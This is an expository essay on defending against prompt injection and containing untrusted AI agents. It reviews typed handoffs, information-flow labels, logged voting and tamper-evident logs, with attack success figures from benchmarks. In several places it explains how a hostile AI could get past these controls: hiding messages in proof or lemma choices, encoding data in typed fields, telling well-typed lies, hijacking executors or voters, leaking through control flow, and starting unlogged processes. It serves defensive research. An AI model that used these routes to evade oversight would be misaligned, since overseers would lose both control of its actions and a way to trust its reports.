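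A hostile AI could also search for a bug in the checker that lets a false proof through. A second, independently written checker makes such an attack harder. For example, in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Anthropic's model Fable. Lean proofs appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it separately in another proof assistant, Isabelle. A second checker doesn't help if both are given the same mistaken statement of the theorem. Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean is processing them, so an overseer who distrusts the sender should check them on an isolated machine.

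A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI chooses which one to send. PSI's system, for example, found stronger versions after its first proof. An AI could hide a message in this choice. If a proof contains 58 lemmas that don't depend on one another, their order alone can carry a 256-bit encryption key. The gate could sort the lemmas and rename the variables, but the AI would still choose the method of proof. Keeping the proof sealed and releasing only the verdict would be safer. This works when people only need to know whether a statement is true, but they wouldn't learn why. The AI can also choose to send no proof, so the overseer shouldn't take a missing proof as evidence that a statement is false.

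With proof-carrying code, the AI also chooses the program. If the policy only forbids touching the relief valve, a script that leaves the valve alone but deletes the sensor archive satisfies it.

Finally, a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027 partly for this reason. They wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. Each author may now submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video of a human author explaining the work, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the list for 2027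 on STOC's website has 1,665. The new rules are good evidence that experts consider the problem serious, but they don't show how many authors fail to understand their papers.

An overseer can often do without that understanding. The gate at the water plant can approve a script without an explanation of why it is safe. But people who use a theorem have to know what follows from it. Aaronson complained that a computer scientist had told 137,000 followers that the new proof killed the dream of quantum supremacy. The proof rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. Readers can draw false conclusions from true answers, and an AI could exploit this by choosing which true answers to give.

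### Which outputs are cheap to check

An output is easy to check if a simple program can confirm it in much less time than it took to find, without relying on anyone's judgement. Some mathematical counterexamples meet this standard even without a formal proof. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* gives the length of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture as 216 characters. Nobody had found one in the previous 87 years.

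Some practical tasks have this property too. Suppose the town needs 10 million litres of water. Pump A costs £3 per million litres, and pump B costs £2 but can supply only 6 million. The agent proposes taking *x* = 4 from A and *y* = 6 from B, for £24. It can also prove that no plan is cheaper. The cost is 3*x* + 2*y*, which equals 3(*x* + *y*) − *y*. Since *x* + *y* must be at least 10 and *y* can't exceed 6, the cost is at least 30 − 6 = 24. Linear programming problems ask for the lowest cost under limits like these, and every solvable one has a short proof of this type, even with thousands of pumps. The company still has to supply the prices and limits from a source the agent can't alter.

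Someone has to check claims about the physical world by inspection. If the agent reports a cracked seal on pump 14, a fitter might confirm it in ten minutes. But if it reports that none of the company's 400 pumps has a cracked seal, checking at that rate would take almost 67 hours. Forecasts are easy to score, but only after the event, so a gate can't use the score to decide whether to act on them. Advice may never get a clear score, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

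Much of the water plant agent's work is of these harder kinds. No proof can establish that "pump 14 is making that noise again" refers to a failing bearing, because the note doesn't contain enough information. But the company can limit what the model that reads the notes may pass to any other model that acts on them.

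## Typed messages between language models

A water company that wants a language model to read its shift notes can split the job between two models, one with tools and one without, and show the notes only to the one without. If somebody plants an instruction in the notes, the only model that reads it can't carry it out.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a two-model design for personal assistants that can read their owner's email, since anyone can send such an assistant an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted text. When the privileged model needs an email summarized, the quarantined model writes the summary and stores it in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable on by name, for example to a program that displays it to the user,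 but can't read its contents.

This is enough for summarizing an email, because the privileged model doesn't need to know what the email is about, but not for repairing a program from a bug report, because the model would have to guess what was wrong. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of this kind, with no communication from the reader to the actor, on 232 real bugs, and the pair fixed none of them.

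### The bug-fixing handoff

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. The design excludes free text because an injected instruction needs words, and the only words that can then reach the privileged model are the designer's own. The quarantined model can send several values together in a record called a handoff, and the model provider's software forces its output to fit the format.

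Their most elaborate handoff is for fixing bugs in public software projects, where anyone can file a report and hide an instruction in it. The quarantined model reads the report, explores its own copy of the code and fills in three fields:

- the kind of bug, from a list of 52
- the expected difficulty of the repair, from a list of three
- a list of suspicious regions of code, each with a file number, a first line, a last line and a role

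The role is one of eight, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". An ordinary program numbers the files beforehand and later turns each number back into a file name.

A planner model that hasn't seen the report then takes the handoff, explores a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in plain English. A judge model that has seen the full report picks the best plan but can return only its number, which carries less than 1.6 bits of information. Finally, the privileged model receives the handoff and the chosen plan and writes the repair.

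To see how much one region can carry, suppose the project has 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each. The file number takes 12 bits, each of the two line numbers takes 10 and the role takes 3:

log₂ 4,096 + 2 × log₂ 1,024 + log₂ 8 = 12 + 20 + 3 = 35 bits.

One region can carry 35 bits, equivalent to five characters of plain text, which is too few to convey much of an instruction. But eight regions can carry 280 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Jacob and colleagues recommend a low limit on the length of any list, because a long list of numbers could encode a message that the receiving model decodes.

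A whole number with no upper limit has the same problem. Computers store text as numbers, so "open the relief valve" can be written as one number with 51 digits. Jacob and colleagues argue that a whole number can't represent a command. Their argument is convincing for a score from 0 to 10, but a language model might be able to decode a 51-digit number. If the quarantined model holds secrets, it could also send an entire file as one enormous number, so the type alone doesn't make the interface narrow.

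### Three tests

Jacob and colleagues tested three agents with and without this protection.

The first was a shopping agent working through 500 instructions in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The quarantined model read each customer review and scored it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged model received only the median scores and the number of reviews. In the attack, a review contained a claim that the product was a banned substance and an instruction for the agent to leave the page.

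The second agent arranged meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned each reply into a list of time slots and put any description of the meeting in a variable that the privileged model couldn't read. The attacker wrote back asking for the user's whole calendar.

The third agent tried to fix 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file.

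| Test | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success rate, unprotected | Attack success rate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the first two rows are a poor guide to how many tasks a current agent would complete or how often these attacks would fool it. The zeros depend much less on the model because they follow from the design, and the researchers measured them mainly to confirm this.

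The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance because a few numbers or time slots contain almost everything they need from the text. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which are very important for fixing the bug but don't fit into the handoff. They also needed a lot of trial and error to find a format that worked this well, and a company would have to repeat that for each new kind of task.

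*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of that effort by letting the acting model choose the question and the type of answer as it goes. The system covers the untrusted parts of a web page, such as comments and reviews, with labelled placeholders. The acting model can then ask a quarantined model questions such as "Is this review positive?" and request a yes or no. With newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4), agents completed about as many of 100 tasks on purpose-built websites as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

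On GitLab, some tasks failed because they required a text answer, such as reporting which new feature someone had asked for. The agents recovered their full performance when the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved. The security of those answers depended on the user noticing anything malicious.

### Labels that travel with the data

A fixed handoff treats everything the quarantined model reads as equally suspect, whereas information-flow control labels each piece of data to record whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Anything a program derives from the data inherits those labels. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind information-flow control in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI agents in a system called FIDES.

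When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with the join of their labels, the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. Trusted data joined with untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A label for trustworthiness can list everyone who might have written the data. If the same two groups were the possible writers of the two documents, the summary's label would list all four people.

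FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows an important action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Ordinary code enforces the policies, so they don't depend on a language model recognising an attack.

In a simple agent, these rules soon block almost everything, because reading one untrusted email makes the whole conversation and every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's design, but leaves trusted results visible. The acting model can open a variable if necessary, which makes its conversation untrusted, or it can query a quarantined model about the contents.

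The labels can also record the type of an answer. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a list to free text. A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important action, but not untrusted free text, because the yes-or-no answer carries only one bit.

Whether an agent needs such an answer depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. "Send my three latest emails to Ann" is data-independent, because the agent can pass them on without reading them. "If any of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data-dependent. FIDES can still do this safely in five steps:

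1. Fetch the emails into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, allowing only yes or no.
3. Open the answer.
4. If it is yes, have the quarantined model put the details into a second variable.
5. Pass that variable to the calendar.

The acting model receives one bit. The calendar entry may still contain a false time or a malicious link, because the acting model did not read the details that went into it.

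Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent with no policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the simple agent or FIDES. The researchers excluded a few cases that the benchmark had scored as successes, including some in which an attack altered text without changing what the agent did. An overseer worried about false information would have counted those altered texts as successful attacks.

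Averaged over the four systems, the checks cut the simple agent's completion rate from about 84% of tasks to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the checks. When the researchers switched to o1, a 2024 reasoning model that handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the simple agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both o1 and the model it replaced are now old, and a current model would probably handle the variables better still.

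However, these results provide little evidence about typed answers, because Costa and colleagues found them unnecessary for most of the AgentDojo tasks and left them out of the tests. The tests support labels and hidden variables. The evidence for typed answers comes mainly from Jacob and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues.

### Leaks through control flow

FIDES tracks where data goes but not what people can infer from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo and then orders a filter if the plant is closing and a pump if it isn't. Neither order contains any text from the memo, but a supplier who knows the rule can tell whether the plant is closing. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because preventing such leaks would rule out nearly every publicly visible action after an agent had read something confidential.

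CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, attempts to track such choices. As Willison explains, it turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the data going into and out of each step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, showed that it still missed some leaks. Their example reveals whether a customer's bank balance is above a certain threshold. It adapts a trick that researchers have known since the 1970s and works roughly like this:

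1. Set two variables, *rich* and *temp*, to "yes".
2. If the balance is above the threshold, change *temp* to "no".
3. If *temp* is still "yes", change *rich* to "no".
4. If *rich* is "yes", email the attacker.

CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a choice based on a secret changes it. If the balance is high, step 2 changes *temp*, and CaMeL marks *temp* as secret. The program then skips step 3, so CaMeL doesn't mark *rich*, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the program skips step 2 and changes *rich* to "no" in step 3. In both cases, *rich* reveals the secret but is labeled public.

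Each run leaks one bit. Garby and colleagues found another one-bit leak: an attacker can learn whether the security policy blocked a run. This leak is more serious because CaMeL automatically retries blocked programs. The retry loop lies outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so an attacker can use it to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation carries a label. It stops a program that tries to change a public conversation based on a secret. Its developers proved in Lean that untrusted or secret data can't influence a result unless the result's label shows it, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proofs apply to the same interpreter that runs the agents. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about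 as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and turning them on halved CaMeL's score.

Garby and colleagues also criticise how FIDES lets small types through, because someone reviewing a run can't tell whether a particular yes or no was an intended exception or a leak. In LLMbda, a programmer has to write an explicit command wherever untrusted data becomes trusted, so an auditor can search for those commands and examine each one.

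### Counting human approvals

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies made secure agents look worse than they were by ignoring this option. Those studies counted a blocked action as a failure but compared the results with those of unprotected agents, which in practice often ask permission for every important action.

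They propose two measures. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals an agent needs over the tasks it completes. TCR@*k*, short for task completion rate, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, fails one and completes the others with 0, 0, 1 and 3 approvals. Its load is 4, and its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60% and its TCR@3 is 80%.

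PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, tries to reduce the load by telling the acting model about the security policies so it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them trusted. For example, if an email lists ten tasks that each require an important action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

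But that one approval is harder to give. The user has to read the whole email and notice any planted instruction, because the agent will treat everything in it as trusted. Human-in-the-loop load counts approvals but not the time or care they take. No people took part in the tests. The researchers counted the approvals that would have been needed and assumed a person would grant them all on legitimate tasks and refuse any that came from an attack.

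On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA had a load up to 1.9 times lower than FIDES and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without any approval. These maximum gains come from different OpenAI models, both from 2025. With o4-mini, the load fell from 36.8 under FIDES to 19.2 under PRUDENTIA, but the share of tasks completed with unlimited approvals also fell, from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, the share completed without any approval rose from 50.1% to 59.1%, but the load fell only from 18.8 to about 17.

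PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use web browsers. The legitimate tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open untrusted text.

### Short hints in free text

The bug-fixing results suggest that some tasks need information that typed messages can't carry. In *Twin Agent*, Hu and colleagues allow short free-text messages across the boundary. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and follows everything the Safe Agent does. At each step, it may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. Only the Safe Agent can change the code, and it never sees the report. A separate check blocks any hint that looks like an injected instruction.

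With GPT-5.2, the pair fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% for an unprotected agent. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 0%. The test used a different selection of bugs and attacks from Jacob and colleagues' test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, short hints seem to avoid most of the loss that typed values caused. The pair cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

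The security argument is weaker. A hint of 100 printable characters can carry 657 bits, almost 19 times as much as one code region, and it can contain an instruction. Hu and colleagues rely on their observation that an injection usually has to be long to deceive a strong model. They tested this by taking over the Explore Agent completely and making it forward hints that another model had optimised to deceive the Safe Agent. The attack succeeded on 11 of the 232 bugs, or 4.7%. It never succeeded when they reran those 11 bugs five times each, so the earlier successes seem to be partly due to chance. But an attacker can keep trying, and the researchers say their design offers no formal guarantee.

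### An untrusted AI as the reader

FIDES and PRUDENTIA protect a benign acting model from malicious text. Kolluri and colleagues state that they trust the user, the tools and the model that plans the actions. If the acting model had harmful aims of its own, it could empty a bank account without reading any untrusted text, and FIDES would label the decision as trusted.

An overseer can reverse the roles by making the untrusted AI the quarantined reader, with no tools. Something the overseer trusts, such as an older and weaker model, an ordinary program or a person, then takes the actions. In the water plant's transform-and-verify guard, for example, a language model reads the shift notes and a simple program checks its requests. If the model may return only a pump number from 1 to 400 and one of eight symptoms, it has 3,200 possible messages, so each one carries up to about 11.6 bits.

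The protection against injected instructions also holds against an AI that is hostile to begin with. Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the quarantined model return any answer that fits the type. A hostile AI can do no more than that through the same channel, so it still can't invent a new command for the actor.

Two features of the original designs need to change, though. Hidden variables carry free text to people and other programs without the acting model seeing it, so an untrusted AI could use a calendar entry to persuade a member of staff to do something. The overseer should remove these variables or treat their contents as hostile. Jacob and colleagues let any information flow from the acting model to the reader. If the reader is an untrusted AI, it should receive only what it needs to answer, because it could pass on secrets in its typed replies.

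Like the guard, the design doesn't prevent a well-typed lie, which is a false answer in the correct format, such as "pump 41, leak" when the notes report a noisy bearing on pump 14. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop such deception. A lie can also have much the same effect as an instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. If that model is hostile, it can get an email forwarded just by choosing that task.

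Some existing defences against false answers assume that the quarantined model is honest until it reads a malicious text. Nikolić and colleagues have the model examine each review in a fresh conversation, so that an instruction hidden in one review can't affect the scores of the others. If a product has 25 reviews, one false score barely moves the median. But an untrusted AI could falsify all 25 scores, because a fresh conversation doesn't remove an aim it acquired in training.

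They also suggest a defence for cases where the agent must pick one item from several, such as the software project the user has in mind. The agent would ask about all the candidates at once and treat more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. A hostile reader could avoid suspicion by saying yes only to the wrong project.

The actor therefore needs independent evidence, as the guard did for the relief valve. Pump 41's vibration sensor could provide it here. In the bug-fixing design, the acting model can read the code and run tests, so a pointer to the wrong lines will often only waste time. But a hostile reader could try to get the acting model to weaken a sound security check by pointing to it and labeling it "incorrect conditional logic".

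Reversing the roles may also waste much of what a powerful AI can do. An AI that could have repaired the program itself is now allowed only to point to suspicious lines, and a weaker model has to write the repair. Jacob and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for the whole bug-fixing system, so their 45% figure may overstate how well a pair with a weaker actor would do. If too much capability is lost, the overseer could keep the stronger model as the actor and have other components vote on each action it logs before the action takes effect.

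## LogAct: an agent that must log each action before taking it

A strong model can remain the actor if it has to announce every action before taking it. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Meta. The model can propose almost anything, including programs it has just written. The system writes each proposal to an append-only log, and other components vote on it before it is carried out. Databases have long used the same order, recording each change before making it so that they can finish or undo a half-made change after a crash.

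### One action, step by step

LogAct splits the agent into parts that communicate through the log. Suppose the water company gives its agent more freedom, and a technician asks it to repair the faulty control script.

1. The driver, which handles the conversation with the language model, reads the technician's message and passes it to the model. The model replies with a short program that edits the script. The driver appends the reply to the log and then, as a separate entry, the program. LogAct calls this second entry an intention.
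2. The voters read the intention, and each appends a vote. One voter might be a fixed rule that rejects any program that touches the relief valve. Another might be a language model that compares the program with the technician's request.
3. The decider counts the votes under a set policy, such as "both voters must agree", and appends either a commit or an abort.
4. After a commit, the executor runs the program and appends the result. After an abort, nothing runs. The driver then gives the outcome to the model, which proposes its next action.

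The voters and the decider together form the gate. Every entry has a type, and each component may append or read only the types it has permission for:

| Entry | Who appends it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail (messages to the agent) | Outside people and agents | Driver |
| Model's reply | Driver | Driver and, optionally, voters |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider and, optionally, voters |
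| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | All components |

The executor can't approve its own work, because it has no permission to append votes or commits. Policy entries change the voters' rules or the number of votes required, so an auditor can tell from the log which rules applied to each action. But any outside person or agent may send mail, and its text goes into the model's next prompt, so the log doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching the model.

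These types are also less restrictive than the water plant's job codes. They control who may write an entry, but an intention can contain any program. The voters therefore have the same difficulty checking programs that a cross-domain guard has checking scripts.

The log is also longer than the narrow agent's 1,000 one-line requests, which would fit on about 20 pages. In one test, an agent took about 30 seconds to write, compile and run a simple program, and filled about 80 KB of log, 70 KB of which was the model's standing instructions. An agent that kept adding the other 10 KB every 30 seconds would write about 29 MB a day, as much text as about 30 long novels.

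### Consistency, Safety and Enforced-Safety

Balakrishnan and colleagues define three properties that such a log can have. Let *I*₁, *I*₂, …, *I*ₙ be the intentions the decider has committed. Let *E*₀ be the initial state of the environment (everything the agent can change), and *E*ₖ its state after the executor has supposedly carried out the first *k* intentions.

- Consistency holds if every *E*ₖ is the result of faithfully carrying out the first *k* intentions from *E*₀.
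- Safety holds if every *E*ₖ satisfies *S*, a set of rules that the system's owner has chosen.
- Enforced-Safety holds if every *E*ₖ satisfies the approximation of *S* that the voters actually apply.

At the water plant, *S* might include the rule that the pressure never exceeds 800 kilopascals. The voters can't check that directly, so they might reject any program that contains the command to shut the relief valve. A program that shuts the valve with a different command would pass. The system would then have Enforced-Safety but not Safety.

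The definitions first assume that nobody else is changing the environment. In a real plant, other people and programs change it all the time, so the researchers also give a weaker version, in which the agent must never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. A voter that approves opening a valve because the pressure is low can't rely on the pressure still being low when the executor acts, so the condition has to be part of the action itself, as in "open the valve only if the pressure is below 800 at that moment".

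### When the voters approve something harmful

If the voters approve a harmful program, the consequences depend on what the program changes.

If the voters approve an unsafe program, it may change only the environment, for example by shutting the relief valve during a pressure surge. Safety fails, but Consistency and Enforced-Safety hold, and an investigator can find the program, the votes for it and its result in the log. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this the common, benign case, but add that it can still be disastrous if the voters' rules differ greatly from the owner's.

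The program may instead alter the executor, which could then report every valve as open whatever its real position. Consistency then fails because the log no longer matches the plant. The overseer can still discover this, but only by comparing the log with evidence that doesn't come from the executor, such as readings from a separate pressure sensor. False results could also affect later votes. In LogAct's main test, the language-model voter read the results of earlier actions before deciding on the next one.

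In the worst case, the program alters or replaces the voters or the decider so that every later action passes. The log may still be accurate, but the votes in it no longer provide a check on the actions. To prevent this, LogAct's design puts the executor on separate infrastructure, under a different identity and with no access to the voters or the decider. Language-model voters normally have no access to the environment, because the executor could leave text there that hijacks them.

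LogAct's executor should be trusted much less than the water plant's, which runs only code that someone has already reviewed. LogAct's executor runs code that the untrusted AI wrote, so the AI is in effect inside it. In the tests, the voters and the decider ran in separate processes from the executor, but the driver ran alongside it. A hijacked executor might therefore have taken over the driver and written its own intentions, though the voters would still have had to approve them.

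### The AgentDojo test

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. They chose a 2024 model that often obeyed planted instructions and compared it with a newer model with no defence.

| Setup | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attack success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no defence | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 s |
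| 2024 model, rule-based voter | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 s |
| 2024 model, rules plus a language-model voter | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no defence | 91.8% | 0% | 13.3 s |

The rule-based voter stopped almost every attack, but it also blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent completed only half its tasks. A second voter, which ran on the same 2024 model as the agent and reviewed only the actions the rules had rejected, recovered most of the lost tasks. With both voters, the agent took 82% longer and used 13% more tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) than with no defence.

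The attacks that still succeeded only required the agent to give a certain reply, and replies, unlike actions, don't go to the voters. A hostile AI could use its replies to manipulate people, just as an oracle could.

The low attack success rate is weak evidence that the voters would stop new attacks. A language model wrote the rules after looking at the tested model's own runs, so the rules were fitted to the attacks they later blocked.

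The voting policy is another reason for caution. Either voter could approve an action alone, and under that policy a second voter can only let more actions through. Suppose one voter wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions and the other 10%, and their mistakes are independent. If either can approve, the share of harmful actions that pass is

1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%.

If both voters must approve, the chance that a harmful action passes is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%. But this policy also blocks more legitimate actions. If the voters wrongly reject 40% and 5% of them, requiring both approvals blocks 43%, while accepting either blocks only 2%. An overseer who suspects the model itself would probably have to accept the extra rejections. These figures also assume that the voters have different weaknesses, which is unlikely if one of them is a copy of the agent's model.

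AgentDojo is now too easy. The newer model resisted every attack without help, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar ones. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks. They stopped every AgentDojo attack by having a language model clean each tool's output before the agent read it. *AgentDyn* (2026) describes most AgentDojo tasks as relatively simple, with an average length of three steps. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that benchmarks with fixed attacks often overestimate how well defences work.

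AgentDojo also assumes that the user and the model are honest until the model reads a planted instruction. LogAct's design doesn't assume this, but this test can't show how well the voters would do against a model trying to get past them.

### The agent has to wait

After LogAct's driver proposes an action, it holds any incoming mail and doesn't call the model again until it has a result or an abort. At most one proposed action is in progress at a time, so the channel isn't asynchronous for the agent, even though the log is append-only. The channel isn't one-way either, because every result goes back to the model.

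The wait is short when software votes. If a person took ten minutes to vote on each action, a repair that needed 30 actions would take at least five hours.

Taking one action at a time makes crashes easier to deal with, because only the last action can be half finished. LogAct doesn't automatically repeat that action, since the executor might then order the same filter twice. Instead, the restarted executor reports the crash in the log, and the model proposes programs to find out what was done and repair it. These programs go to the voters like any others.

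In one test, an agent was computing checksums, short codes that reveal whether data has changed, for 2,000 folders. It was so slow that the researchers stopped it after 1,184. A second agent read the first one's log, replaced the slow part of the program and processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The decider approved everything automatically, so the test is evidence that the log helps with recovery, but not that voters can tell a sound repair from a harmful one.

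### Making the log tamper-evident

LogAct's permissions stop the executor from forging votes, but an intruder who took over the log's storage might be able to rewrite old entries. Cryptographic hashes can make such changes detectable. A hash is a code, often 32 bytes long, that a program computes from data of any length. Changing one letter of the data produces a very different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

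In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry therefore changes every later hash, and an auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. But to prove that a particular entry is in the chain, the log's operator may have to send a hash for every later entry. For the first of a million entries, that comes to about 32 MB.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, needs much less. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses hash trees so that a site's owner can find out if somebody has obtained a false certificate in its name. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies how the trees work. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator hashes *a* and *b* together to get *g*, *c* and *d* to get *h*, and *g* and *h* to get the root, *k*. An auditor has kept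 only *k* and wants proof that the fourth entry is in the log. The operator sends the entry with *c* and *g*. The auditor computes *d* from the entry, *h* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *g* and *h*. If the root matches *k*, the entry is in the log.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

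The same tree can show that nobody has altered old entries. If the log grows from four entries to seven, the operator combines the three new entries into a hash *l*, and the new root is the hash of *k* and *l*. An auditor who kept *k* needs only *l* to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, this check takes at most 21 hashes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. Both versions would pass these checks, so the auditors would have to compare roots to catch this. Laurie and colleagues don't specify how to do so, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A hash tree also can't show that an entry was true when written, so it doesn't protect against an executor that misreports its results.

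Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, built a tamper-evident log for AI agents. It chains the records of an agent's file accesses and network connections, groups them and sends the root of each group's hash tree to an append-only ledger on another system. A new encrypted web connection opens only after that ledger has confirmed the record, because data can't be taken back once it has been sent. This adds 259 milliseconds per connection. The agents in their tests opened an average of 14.6 connections per task, so each task took 3.8 seconds (about 4%) longer.

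File accesses are much more frequent and don't wait. Their records go to the ledger every two seconds, so an intruder who took over the logging machine could secretly change only the last few seconds of them. The log also adds an entry every ten seconds when the agent is idle. If the entries stop, an auditor knows that the log has failed or someone has switched it off.

### What a perfect log can't do

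Even a log that nobody can alter can't undo what the agent has done. The agent can sometimes compensate for a mistake, for example by cancelling an order, but it can't make an attacker forget an encryption key. Logging before acting prevents harm only because it gives the voters a chance to reject an action. Once they have approved an irreversible action, the log serves only as evidence.

A log also can't record actions that bypass it. LogAct records the program that the executor is about to run and the result the executor reports, but not everything the program does in between. An approved program could start a second one that stays on the machine for weeks and never writes to the log. An auditor would then have a complete record of what the voters approved, but it would omit anything the AI did through the second program.

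Complete mediation would require the operating system and the network to confine the executor. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider a tightly restricted sandbox but object that it would make agents less useful in production systems. An overseer of an untrusted AI has more reason to accept that loss of usefulness, especially where a single unrecorded action could do serious damage.

### Agentic Redux and Cordon

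*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a system that limits what agents can propose. Several agents send typed actions to a central "meta-agent". Each agent sees only part of the system's data and can't change any of it. The meta-agent sees all the data and approves an action only if every invariant (a rule that must always hold) would still hold afterwards.

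For example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One plans a $45,000 purchase and the other a $60,000 purchase. Each is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. If the agents act separately, both purchases may go through. The meta-agent would approve the first proposal it handles and reject the second.

Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose, even if they are hijacked or deliberately hostile. Sterling also proves that each decision adds exactly one entry to an append-only ledger, that nothing else adds entries, and that entries never change. In LogAct's terms, Sterling proves Enforced-Safety for a mathematical model of the system.

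The proof is possible because each typed action has a known effect on the recorded data, which is not true of the programs in LogAct. But somebody has to define the actions and invariants for every kind of work. Sterling did this for the disclosure of security flaws and for Arizona's rules on paying for drug tests. The system will enforce an invariant even if it is badly written. The invariants also apply to the recorded data, so they can all hold while a valve is stuck open if the record shows it as closed. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate layer of monitoring around each agent.

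*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays an agent's actions so that it can judge the task as a whole. In one example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the repair team. Each step seems reasonable, but the message may give away the key. Cordon makes changes to local files in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which earlier results each step used. When the task is finished, it checks the combined effects, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

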